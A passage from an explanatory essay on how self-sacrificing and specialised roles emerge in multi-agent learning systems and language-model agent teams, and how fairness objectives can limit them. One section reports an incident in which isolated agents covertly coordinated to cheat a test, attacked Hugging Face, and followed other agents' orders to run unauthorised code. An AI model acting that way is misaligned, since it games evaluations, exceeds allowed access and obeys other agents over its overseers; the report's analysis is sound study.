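A second experiment kept all kitchens the same size. Pairs with one pot had an average divergence of 0.68, compared with 0.28 for pairs with two. The correlation with S strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier was right 91% of the time. This accuracy is uncertain, because the reported scores are consistent with one error in a test set of only 11 cases.

The most important failure came in a third experiment, which enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy. For a soup with three onions, that strategy was for both cooks to do everything. In the smallest layout, the average divergence was 0.31 and the average reward was 13.7. In the largest of the layouts that also gave the agents more to explore, the divergence was 0.75 and the reward was 6.7. The agents had apparently settled on narrow jobs because these were easier to learn. When the researchers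 added space without giving the agents more to explore, rewards also fell, but the divergence showed no consistent trend.

Roles can therefore appear when the task does not require them, which the division-of-labour view alone does not predict. The credit-assignment view explains this more easily because it distinguishes the best plan from the one agents learn. Engineers cannot infer that a team needs roles just because they emerge.

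### The cost of switching

Both tests leave out the time that agents lose when they switch jobs. Mieczkowski and colleagues assume that switching is free, and Amir and colleagues list the effect of the environment's dynamics as an open question. In Cleanup, agents have a reason to specialise because walking between the river and the field takes time. Without the walk they would have little reason to, since apple growth depends on how much waste the team removes in total.

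In 2012 Heather Goldsby and her colleagues tested how task-switching costs affect groups of digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. As these costs rose, groups increasingly evolved a division of labour. When the costs were high, many individuals could no longer do the tasks outside their group. Time lost by switching also produced specialists in the insect colonies simulated by Duarte and colleagues. Switching costs explain why an agent stays in a job, but they do not make one job worse than another.

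### Dirty work

A later experiment did produce a role that was much worse than the others. Some of a cell's chemical work damages its DNA. According to the dirty work hypothesis, this is why many-celled organisms have body cells, which do the damaging work, and germ cells, which stay idle and pass on undamaged genes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with 400 digital organisms of up to 25 cells each.

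Every cell was a program that could copy itself and earn resources for its organism by performing logical functions. All but one of these functions could cause mutations in the cell that performed them. An organism that had collected enough resources reproduced, replacing another organism. A randomly chosen cell founded the offspring and could pass on any mutations it carried. A cell could also run an instruction that permanently barred it and its descendant cells from being chosen. These cells correspond to a sterile caste, since they could work for the organism but never start a new one.

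The researchers varied only how likely the functions were to cause mutations, with 30 runs at each level. Without damage, few cells gave up reproduction. Sterility peaked at 72% of cells, and at that level the sterile cells performed 99% of the damaging work. A sterile cell performed 64 damaging functions on average, compared with 0.6 for a cell that could still reproduce. At the highest levels of damage, sterility became less common. *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, a summary of the study, suggests that the work had become too harmful to be worth doing.

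The sacrifice evolved in two steps. First, some cells took on most of the damaging work but could still reproduce. This let the organism grow faster and kept the other cells intact. Later, the cells doing this work lost the ability to reproduce, so their damaged programs were not passed to the next generation. To test whether the first step mattered, Goldsby and colleagues blocked it by spreading the damage evenly among all the cells that could still reproduce. Only 6% of cells then became sterile.

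This is strong evidence that the task can determine whether a sacrificial role evolves. In every version, cells came from a single founder and organisms competed with one another, so the conditions for kin selection and group selection were present. More damage made an organism's cells less closely related, because they accumulated different mutations, yet up to a point it produced more sterility.

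The result is still compatible with Hamilton's rule. A cell with a damaged program loses little by not reproducing, so c is low, and b is high because its mutations stay out of the next generation. Among termites, too, the worst job, bursting in a fight, goes to old individuals with the least left to lose, but the cell had little to lose because it had already been doing the job.

### How many, and which ones

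An engineer can estimate how many agents will fill each role by finding the allocation with the highest group reward. That gives one guard in the team of four and two collectors for each heavy food item. But the number also depends on how the agents learn, and they do not always reach the best allocation. In the six-agent version of Cleanup, four agents became cleaners under a full group reward, and two did when a fifth of the reward was individual.

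Groups can also reach the ideal ratio of workers between tasks without lasting roles, so a correct forecast of the ratio does not show whether such roles will form. In one version of the colonies that Duarte and colleagues simulated with neural networks, the ideal was three workers on one task for every one on the other, and switching tasks carried no penalty. The colonies reached this ratio, but in 19 of 20 simulations their workers switched tasks more often than expected by chance. In the threshold model, by contrast, Duarte and colleagues report that specialists sometimes evolved with no direct benefit from specialising, as a side effect of strong selection for an uneven split of workers.

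If four agents are identical, an engineer can predict only that each has a one-in-four chance of becoming the guard. A better forecast needs some difference between them, such as position, battery charge, or how much weight each gives to the others' payoffs. In Goldsby and colleagues' digital organisms, cells started with nearly the same program and used information from their surroundings to divide the work. At the level of damage where sterility peaked, cells relied on messages from neighbours in 29 of 30 runs and on their location in 12. Someone who knew the evolved program could have predicted a cell's job from its location or the messages it had received, but nobody could have predicted it from the reward alone.

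### The roles that emerged in Avalon-M1

In *Avalon-M1*, a chief executive and up to eight specialists share weights and a group reward, and only text distinguishes them. No one assigned the specialists' roles in advance, so the experiment shows which roles training favoured.

Zarov and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 120 billion parameters on about 38,000 examples produced by another model. They then trained it for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, financial trading and research. At the start of a task, the chief executive chooses how many specialists to hire and gives each a title, a role description and a set of tools. It can hire or fire at any time. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work.

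The recipe encourages teamwork by reducing the reward of teams that leave positions unfilled and by ending each task at a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five. Without a deadline, one slow agent would earn the same group reward as eight that finish sooner. The penalty for unfilled positions therefore partly explains the size of the teams, but the chief executive was free to choose the jobs.

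The way teams divided their work changed considerably over training.

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles, share of hires in software builds | 1% | 11% |
| Reviewing roles, share of job titles | 13% | 26% |
| Teams with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Software plans that give each agent a component | 71% | 36% |
| Software plans with separate building, testing and review | 22% | 49% |

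Lead roles stayed near 1% for the first 80 steps and then rose steadily. On a benchmark outside the training set, they rose from 2% to 8% of hires. In research tasks, teams hired fewer researchers and more agents to check results, while in business simulations they hired more risk managers. All the teams shared the same weights and the same kind of reward, so these differences between types of work fit the division-of-labour view.

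### Predictions from economics

Economists made predictions about such organisations long before anyone trained one. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont argued in 1994 that when processing information takes time, an efficient organisation usually has a hub through which the information passes. This held in *Avalon-M1*, where specialists in software teams with a lead read the lead's record 15 times as often as that of any other colleague and sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages.

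Roy Radner's 1993 model was only partly right. It predicts that managers summarise their subordinates' work and so reduce the work of the level above. The chief executive did rely on the lead. It read the lead's record 25 times as often as those of other specialists, and read the other specialists' records 89% less than in teams without a lead. But the lead did not mainly write summaries. It made twice as many tool calls for production work as the other specialists, and only 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

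Zarov and colleagues find a closer match in software engineer Frederick Brooks's "surgical team", in which one person builds the product and the others support that person. The economic theory predicted that a hub would form, but not that the hub would be the main builder.

Brooks also warned that communication becomes a burden as teams grow. If every agent talks to every other and each link takes a fraction c of an agent's time, a team of n agents spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. If messages follow a reporting tree, the share is 2c(n − 1)/n. Teams with one specialist spent 12% of their working time on coordination. With the same c, a team with eight specialists would spend 96% if everyone talked to everyone, and 21% in a tree. The measured share for these larger teams was 30%, much closer to the tree. That may still be too much, since large teams scored best when they spent 15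 to 20% of their time coordinating.

### Do the roles help?

The growth of lead and review roles does not prove that they made the teams better. Zarov and colleagues report one training run and did not compare otherwise identical teams with and without these roles. The model had also learned from text in which software teams have lead engineers, so the reward may have favoured a familiar arrangement over others the model never tried.

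The lead role grew most in software, yet large teams did not do well on coding tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a team with up to eight specialists scored 41.6%, while the same model working alone scored 48.3%. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks that are easier to divide, the team scored 37.0% and the single agent 21.4%. *The Decoder* reports a similar contrast from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. Teams of language models did up to 81% better than a single agent in financial analysis, which agents can do in parallel, but 39 to 70% worse in a planning task where every step changed what the next one required. These comparisons show when a team does better than a single agent, but they don't show whether its members will specialise.

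*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of roles more directly. In each team, a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running the same model, solved mathematics and science problems. Deleting the role instructions removed most of the specialisation without making the first submitted answers less accurate.

After a wrong first answer, the teams with roles did worse. Their reviewers often withheld approval, so the teams submitted fewer answers and received less feedback from an outside evaluator. With one of the models, forcing the team to submit an answer in every cycle raised the share of failures it later corrected from 20% to 61%. The result shows that agents can specialise clearly without any benefit to the team. It does not show that learned reviewers are useless, because the researchers assigned these roles, whereas those in *Avalon-M1* developed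 through training.

Neither a lead nor a reviewer needs to make a sacrifice, because the training tasks in *Avalon-M1* give them no separate payoff to lose. Zarov and colleagues tested sacrifice in a scenario outside the training tasks. To predict a role like the guard's, an engineer would also have to work out what an agent would lose by doing each job.

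## Does the readiness to sacrifice outlast the group reward?

The reward shapes an agent's policy during training, but the trained agent usually does not observe it. An agent that learned to guard under a group reward may therefore keep guarding where each agent has its own score, if the new situation looks enough like the old one.

Further training on an individual reward should remove the habit, but this can take a long time. Suppose the single-weight policy from the comparison with natural selection is trained with a step size of 0.01, and guarding now lowers the agent's reward by 3 points. An agent that guards 99% of the time then needs about 3,600 average updates to fall to 50%. The drop from 99% to 90% takes about 3,200 of them, because an agent that nearly always guards rarely receives the higher reward for not guarding.

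A language model may also have learned a readiness to make sacrifices from human writing, before anyone trained it on a group reward. To show that the readiness is left over from a group reward, researchers have to rule out this and other sources.

### A crew with too little air

Zarov and colleagues tested their team-trained model in situations that its training did not include. They used ten checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from between steps 50 and 200 of its training. The weights stayed fixed during the tests.

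In the test of self-sacrifice, eight agents are in an undersea station without enough breathing gas to last until a rescue bell arrives. If two of them leave in time, the other six can survive. An agent that leaves dies in the water. The agents can discuss what to do and draw lots, but no agent has to follow the result. The gas reserve is measured in person-days, so an early departure saves more gas than a late one.

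Some agents chose to die at every checkpoint. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough of them left in time. At step 50, however, an average of 0.73 agents per run left in addition to the two who had to. From step 150 onwards, this number was between 0.03 and 0.30. The average number of survivors rose from 5.23 at step 50 to 5.60 at steps 186 to 190. (Two necessary deaths and at most 0.30 unnecessary ones would leave at least 5.70 survivors, so the count of departures seems to miss a few deaths.)

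Agents picked by the crew's own lottery left 61% of the time at step 50, 77% at step 170 and 68% at step 200. The difference between 61% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

The crew first ran out of gas at step 200, in 2 of 30 runs. In both, most of the agents picked by the lottery declined to go and nobody else volunteered. One of them had written that it was "happy to go if the group thinks I should", but the others did not decide for it. On day 7 the reserve reached zero with seven agents still aboard. By then, that agent was arguing that leaving meant certain death, but that if it stayed, the bell might come early or the figures might be slightly off.

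These two runs account for most of the drop in average survivors to 5.10 at step 200. If everyone aboard died in both, the other 28 runs averaged about 5.5. Two failures are also too few to establish a trend. If failures were equally likely at every checkpoint, two would occur at the same checkpoint about one time in ten.

### Did the group reward cause it?

The crew test cannot show that the group reward made the agents willing to die for one another. The earliest result comes from step 50, after the model had already had some training with the group reward. Zarov and colleagues also lacked the computing power to train a matching model to work alone. The readiness may therefore come from the original model, whose training data presumably included many stories about people who give their lives for others, or from the examples used to fine-tune it.

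The fall in unnecessary deaths is easier to connect with the group reward. Once two agents have left in time, a third departure saves nobody, just as a second guard lowers the team total in the guard example. Training on joint results could teach agents to notice when another agent has already done a job. The agents picked by lottery were no less likely to leave at the end than at the start, so the improvement looks more like better coordination than less willingness to die. Other parts of the training could also have produced it.

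Another test suggests that the model makes some sacrifices for reasons unrelated to its team. Agents playing engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. At every checkpoint, at least 99% refused, and one wrote that it would rather forfeit its bonus than approve a product that could catch fire. The customers it was protecting were not on its team, so concern for teammates' payoffs does not explain the refusal.

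### Cooperation in other games

If training had given the model a general concern for others' payoffs, the model should also have cooperated more in other games. The results there were mixed.

| Behaviour | Step 50 | In between | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share contributed, no punishment | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods: share contributed, with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
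| Stag hunt: agents that chose the stag | 98% | Declining | 56% |
| Two teams: tokens spent against the other team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150 to 165 | 10–12% |

In a public goods game, each player keeps part of an allowance and puts the rest into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among all players. If each token doubles and there are four players, a player who contributes a token gets half a token back, and the other three get 1.5 tokens in total. Contributing therefore raises a mixed reward when the weight w on the others' payoffs is above 1/3. An agent that still acted as if it had a full group reward would contribute everything in every round.

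The agents began generously at every checkpoint, but from step 150 onwards, 71% of runs ended with a final round in which nobody contributed, up from 23% at step 100. A contribution in the final round can no longer encourage others to contribute later, so the agents may have been giving partly to keep the others giving. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed high throughout.

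The stag hunt tests trust more than sacrifice. In each of three rounds, eight agents choose between a hare, worth a guaranteed 4 tokens, and a stag, which they catch only if at least six of them hunt it. The average number of successful stag hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47. But choosing the hare is not necessarily selfish. If the other seven hunt hares, an agent that hunts the stag lowers the group's total from 32 tokens to 28, assuming that a failed hunt earns nothing. The hare would then be the better choice under a full group reward as well.

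The agents' reasoning fits this interpretation. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 on, while openly self-interested reasoning did not become more common. Later checkpoints also produced longer reasoning, about 1,100 words per agent instead of 700, but coordinated less often.

In the game with two teams, agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefits all eight players. Training greatly reduced spending against the other team, so there is no sign here that a group reward made the agents more hostile to outsiders. The reward did not make them generous to outsiders either, since the common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens. The share that agents kept for themselves rose from 20% to about half. In a fishing game, the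 agents requested close to the sustainable quota at every checkpoint and never exhausted the stock.

Helpfulness grew much more consistently inside the training tasks, where the agents shared a reward. The proportion of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Zarov and colleagues conclude that, outside those tasks, cooperation lasts when others enforce it or when it benefits the agent within the episode, and declines when it relies on trust.

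This is evidence that a group reward doesn't produce a general concern for others. Agents might still behave like teammates, but only in situations that resemble the teamwork they trained on.

### Sacrifice among OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began cooperating to cheat the test. Roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved.

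*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

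A shared goal explains much of the cooperation. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored, which could have helped each of them. Only 21 showed an interest in helping the others. The "self-risking experiments" described by Wijk and colleagues need a further explanation, because in these an agent risked failing its own task to obtain information for the rest.

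The agents divided this work. One agent with a large remaining budget for its task became the main coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It had taken over from an agent with the same task and a smaller budget. That earlier agent passed on its notes. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

The coordinator often made another long-running agent a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to become test subjects. As among termites, the most dangerous work went mainly to those with the least left to lose. The coordinator stayed in its role, but a test subject might take part in only one experiment, which ended its run. The group kept the role filled by finding new agents.

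Some of the losses were severe. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its run and promised to report the result, but sent no further messages. The other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. During another risky series of tests, seven agents stopped within five minutes. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four such stops, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the tests caused them.

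Many test subjects thought they had already lost their own score, because they had seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A second agent pressed the first to keep its word, arguing that the first had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote in its reasoning that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead.

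An agent with a very large budget also hesitated before agreeing. Its reasoning ended: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

These agents wrongly believed that the grader checked how they had found their answers. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so an agent that wrecked its own run made a real sacrifice, even if it believed it was giving up almost nothing.

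Agent 49903 had proposed one type of experiment that several agents near the end of their budgets then tried, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting its task. It estimated that the experiment had a more than 10%, and perhaps more than 20%, chance of making it fail the task, and it judged that the existing evidence was already good enough.

These cases show that agents made sacrifices for the group, but not how often. Wijk and colleagues do not give a total for the self-risking experiments. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it often adopted the agents' viewpoint and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

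### Carry-over, obedience or a cost near zero

One explanation is that the agents, which OpenAI had trained on group rewards, continued to act for the group in a test with individual scores. Some of their reasoning fits this, as agents described experiments as altruistic or noted that the results would help their peers but not themselves. The first wave of agents to try 49903's idea also began before the coordinator started assigning recruiters to it.

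There is some evidence of suitable training. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, writes that in May OpenAI was training a model to collaborate with other agents and be highly persistent. OpenAI confirms that it lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and test runs. It also found rare cases during training in which agents without teamwork tools discovered their own ways to collaborate, which it believes began as generalisation from multi-agent training.

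But that belief concerns unauthorised collaboration, not sacrifice, and OpenAI does not say how it calculated rewards in multi-agent training. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their willingness to accept assignments. The investigators did not pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the training causes of the behaviour.

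Even a shared reward might not teach the sacrifice seen in the incident. Suppose a lead agent sends out five helpers and all six receive a reward for the lead's final answer. A helper whose line of research fails loses nothing, because it had no answer of its own to submit. This training could teach agents that a single run is expendable, but it would not give them practice weighing their own score against other agents' scores.

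Another explanation is obedience. Helpers that do well in training by carrying out a lead agent's assignments may learn to follow other agents' instructions, even if they don't understand how the work benefits the group. One test subject reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that it should "obey collective". OpenAI describes a similar case in which an agent decided not to run unauthorised code, but ran it when another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline.

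Obedience does not explain the agents that volunteered without being assigned, or those that refused. Of those that refused, some left the group after recognising the attack as unethical, and others vetoed particular tactics. In the crew test, deference even prevented a sacrifice, because the agents picked by lottery waited for the group to decide and the group left the decision to them.

The remaining explanation is that the agents give up very little when they sacrifice, at least by their own estimate. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of success for each of 100 other agents by one percentage point, which adds up to one extra success on average. Under Hamilton's rule, an agent with an 80% chance of passing its own task should run the experiment only if its w is above 0.8, while an agent that thinks it has a 2% chance needs only a w above 0.02.

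This fits the recruiters' preference for agents with little budget left, the arguments about scores that were already lost, and 49903's refusal. But the pattern is hard to interpret, because if the recruiters mostly asked agents with little to lose, most test subjects would have little to lose even if other agents had been equally willing.

A small loss also cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent with no concern for the others would have no reason to accept even that. Hope of a returned favour does not explain the sacrifice either when the experiment ends the agent's run. Some other motive is still necessary, such as carry-over from a group reward, obedience, or helpfulness that the model learned elsewhere. The reported cases suggest that having little to lose made sacrifice easier and that recruiters influenced who made it, but they do not show where the willingness came from.

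### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, in the same teams and with the same kinds of messages. One copy would be rewarded with its own payoff and the other with a full group reward. A third copy would get no further training, to show what the model was willing to do before this training.

All three would then take tests with individual scores and fixed weights. The researchers would randomly vary how likely an agent was to pass its own task, how much the others would gain from its sacrifice, and whether a coordinator told it to make one. The table shows when each explanation predicts a sacrifice. The last column assumes that the agent cares slightly about the others.

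| Situation | Carry-over from group reward | Obedience | Cost near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others gain a lot, nobody asks, own task likely to succeed | Yes | No | No |
| Others gain nothing, coordinator orders it, own task likely to succeed | No | Yes | No |
| Others gain a lot, nobody asks, own task already lost | Yes | No | Yes |

The comparison between the two trained copies matters most. If the copy with the group reward made more sacrifices in the first situation, the reward would be the cause, since the copies would differ in nothing else. If both copies followed useless orders equally often, the obedience would come from the original model or from working in teams, and researchers could tell which by testing the untrained copy. By varying the costs and benefits, they could also estimate the w at which each copy starts to make sacrifices and compare it with the w used in training.

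Such an experiment would need more runs than the crew test had at each checkpoint. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of sacrifice from 60% to 75%, researchers would need about 150 independent decisions from each copy.

Comparing models from different companies would be a poor substitute. Zarov and colleagues report that a team of 100 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 formed two levels of leadership on one type of task and none on another. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ in their data, training and instructions, so a difference in their readiness to sacrifice would not show whether a group reward had caused it.

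## Can sacrificial roles be limited without losing the gains of teamwork?

Designers sometimes want agents to sacrifice themselves. If cheap robots are searching a collapsed building, losing one to find a survivor is a good trade, and a group reward encourages it. If the robots are expensive, the first remedy is to subtract the value of any lost robot from the group reward. If guarding destroyed a robot worth 10 points, a lone guard would bring the team total to 6 − 10 = −4, and the group reward would no longer favour guarding.

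Limits make more sense when agents serve different users, because an agent's loss is then a person's loss. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of traffic lights, where each agent controls one intersection and drivers at different intersections have conflicting interests. The paper therefore defines fairness between users, not between agents. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* uses the example of a healthy person who gives a kidney to a stranger. The donation raises total welfare, but requiring it would be unfair to the donor.

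Groups of agents can also put their own aims before their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Sharing losses fairly within the group does not solve that problem.

### A floor under each agent's payoff

If the designer of the guard team requires every agent to average at least 0 points a round over an episode, no agent can be the permanent guard, because that role averages −3. The agents can still take turns guarding, which gives each an average of (−3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 0.75. The team earns 3 points a round either way, so the requirement rules out a permanent guard without lowering the team's total, whereas the group reward alone favors neither arrangement.

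The floor has to apply to an average over several rounds, because a floor of 0 in every round would forbid guarding altogether. Switching guards need not reduce the team's reward much, since shifts can be long. If the team loses 1 point with each change of guard, a 40-round episode with four ten-round shifts loses only 3 of its 120 points, and each agent still averages 0.73 points per round.

Fairness lowers the team's total more when the agents differ. Suppose again that one agent has a nearly empty battery and loses only 1 point by guarding, so the team total is 5 when it guards and 3 when another agent does. A floor of 0 lets this agent guard in at most two-thirds of the rounds, which lowers the highest possible average total from 5 to 4.33. If guarding destroys the agent that does it, no agent can take a second turn. A lottery can then give every agent the same risk, but the one chosen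 is still destroyed.

### Rewards that favour the worst off

Instead of setting a floor, a designer can replace the team total with an objective that gives more weight to low payoffs. One such objective sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Another, called proportional fairness, adds up the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks arrangements the same way as multiplying the payoffs. Only positive numbers have logarithms, so the last column of the table is calculated after adding 4 points to every payoff.

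| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Total | Lowest | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody guards | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| One permanent guard | −3, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | −3 | −0.63 | 216 |
| Taking turns | 0.75 each | 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 509 |

Both objectives rank taking turns first and a permanent guard last, but neither rules out sacrifice in general. If the designer adds 10 points instead of 4, the products are 10,000 with no guard, 12,096 with a permanent guard and 13,355 with turns. A permanent guard is then better than none, because a loss of 3 points is a smaller share of 10 than of 4.

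The parameter α sets where an objective falls on a range from the team total, through proportional fairness, to the lowest payoff. The objective is the sum of x^(1−α) / (1−α) over all payoffs x, or the sum of log x when α is 1. It equals the team total when α is 0 and depends increasingly on the lowest payoff as α grows. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts an existing training method for teams to these objectives. The algorithm weights improvements in each agent's payoff by x^(−α). With 4 points added, a permanent guard has 1 point and its teammates have 6 each, so an extra point for the guard gets 6 times the weight of one for a teammate when α is 1, and 36 times when α is 2.

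These objectives can still permit a permanent guard if they apply to expected payoffs, as those of Zimmer and colleagues do. Suppose a lottery before each episode picks one agent to guard throughout. Every agent then has the same expected payoff of 0.75, so the lottery scores as well as a rota. The lottery may be acceptable if the team runs thousands of episodes, but not if it runs only one.

### What fairness costs in practice

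Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, reward each agent according to the group's success and its own distance from the average:

reward = (ū / c) / (ε + |u / ū − 1|).

Here u is the agent's average payoff so far, ū is the average over all agents, c is the largest payoff possible in one step, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Being ahead of the average lowers the reward as much as being behind it by the same amount. In the guard example, with c = 2 and ε = 0.1, a permanent guard would get a reward of 0.07 and each teammate 0.21. If they shared the work equally, each would get 3.75, so even the protected agents do better by taking their turn as guard.

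In one experiment, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. Leaving it to another agent is a small sacrifice. The table gives the proportion of time the resource was in use and the shares of the worst-off and best-off agents.

| Reward | Resource in use | Worst-off | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 96% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average payoff of all agents | 84% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
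| Lowest payoff of any agent | 47% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fair reward, one policy | 57% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Fair reward, several policies | 90% | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Use was 6 percentage points lower under the best fair version, but every agent got a substantial share. Rewarding the lowest payoff directly did much worse, even for the worst-off agent. Jiang and Lu attribute this to a credit-assignment problem, because the lowest payoff depends on everyone's behaviour and a single agent can do little to change it.

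The last two rows show that the learning method matters as much as the reward. In the more successful version, each agent had one policy for pursuing its own payoff and several with other aims, and a controller switched between them. The controller tended to choose the self-interested policy when the agent was below average and one of the others when it was above.

Fairness can also raise the total when a group needs every member's contribution, because it keeps all of them supplied. In a simulated factory, five agents each made a different part of one product, so the slowest agent limited production. The fair agents made 48 products, while agents rewarded for their own payoff made 19.

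Zimmer and colleagues object that this reward assumes equal access to resources. In their simulation of nine intersections, some of which naturally had more traffic, Jiang and Lu's method produced the longest total waiting time of all the methods tested. The agents that Zimmer and colleagues trained on the sorted and weighted sum produced the shortest. Each of these agents first learned to serve its own intersection, then gradually switched to the team's objective over the first half of training.

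A fair objective can also make cooperation easier to sustain. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 2 points and can cooperate by giving up 1 point so that the other gains 3. With ordinary payoffs, cooperation needs a w of at least 1/3. If both players' payoffs enter as logarithms, a formula in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* gives a threshold of only 0.16. A player that defects against a cooperating partner gains 1 point but leaves the partner with 1 instead of 4, and the logarithm makes that loss larger relative to the gain. The paper also reports that in Cleanup, the fair objective kept agents out of highly specialised, unequal roles and raised efficiency when the agents differed.

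### Sharing a role over time

Most of these rewards require each agent to know the others' payoffs, but vehicles from rival manufacturers, for example, might not disclose theirs. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has each agent learn to predict its own payoff from what it observes and does. The agent then uses the same predictor to estimate others' payoffs from what it sees happen to them. In Cleanup, agents that disliked inequality and used these estimates produced more than agents that knew the true payoffs, and their worst-off member got more than twice as much.

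The researchers also found that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. To address this, they added a ledger that tracks every agent's estimated payoffs across episodes and gives less weight to gains by agents that have been ahead. They tested it in Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave. The same agents always pulled the lever until the ledger was added, after which the agents shared the job.

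Another way to rotate a role is to assign it by an agent's situation rather than its identity. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) finds that unfair divisions arise even in teams with a single shared objective, and proposes equivariant policies, under which two agents that swapped situations would also swap actions. "Guard if you are nearest the entrance" is such a rule, but it rotates the job only if the agents' starting positions vary. The work also describes a softer version that penalises departures from this symmetry instead of forbidding them, which reduces the loss in team performance.

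Whichever method a designer chooses, they should measure fairness by each agent's own payoff, since a full group reward is the same for every agent by definition. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) similarly leaves gifts between agents out of its fairness measure.

### Limiting how far policies differ

A permanent guard has to behave differently from its teammates, so a designer might try to limit sacrifice by limiting those differences. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method that fixes them at a chosen level. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and a deviation of its own:

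policy = shared part + (D / D̂) × own deviation.

D is the diversity the designer wants, and D̂ is the current diversity of the deviations. Diversity is the average distance between two agents' actions in the same situation, taken over all pairs of agents and many situations. If one robot's deviation pushes it 1 unit to the left and another's pushes it 1 unit to the right, D̂ is 2. Setting D to 0.5 shrinks both pushes to 0.25 units. The reward stays the same. Rescaling only when D̂ exceeds D makes D an upper limit rather than a fixed level.

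Setting the diversity level D too low can hurt performance. When two agents had to reach different goals but D was 0, both learned to stop halfway between the goals. Raising D can help. In a game of tag, two chasers trained without a set D reached a diversity of 0.3 and ran straight after their target. With D set to 0.6, they nearly doubled their reward by spreading out and cutting off the target's escape. Bettini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing D takes some knowledge of the task.

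Limiting the diversity of a team's policies is an imprecise way to limit sacrifice because diversity, the average distance between pairs of policies, does not take payoffs into account. Suppose a lone guard's policy differs by a distance d from those of its three identical teammates. Three of the six pairs differ, so the diversity is 0.5d. If the team instead splits into two groups of two with different jobs, also d apart, four pairs differ and the diversity is 0.67d. An upper limit of 0.6d would therefore allow the lone guard but forbid the more balanced division. Even a limit of 0 would allow a permanent guard, since identical policies can act differently in different positions.

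### Assigning the jobs

A designer can also assign jobs directly, such as by writing a rota or by giving the self-sacrificing job to the agent that would lose least by doing it. This makes the sacrifice predictable, but it keeps the team from discovering a better arrangement. Fixed roles can also hinder the team's work, as Yang and colleagues found when reviewers withheld answers that would have brought useful feedback.

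If only the coordinator is trained and the workers stay frozen, as in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the workers cannot learn from the group reward to sacrifice themselves more readily. But the coordinator can still learn to give the same worker every job that requires sacrifice, and that worker may already be inclined to obey. To limit the role, the designer has to build the floor or the rota into the coordinator's reward or rules.

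### Enforcement in insect colonies

Insect colonies face the opposite problem, because their members can gain by escaping a sacrificial role. Many workers can lay eggs that develop into males. In some species, other workers eat or remove those eggs, or attack workers whose ovaries are developing, which biologists call worker policing.

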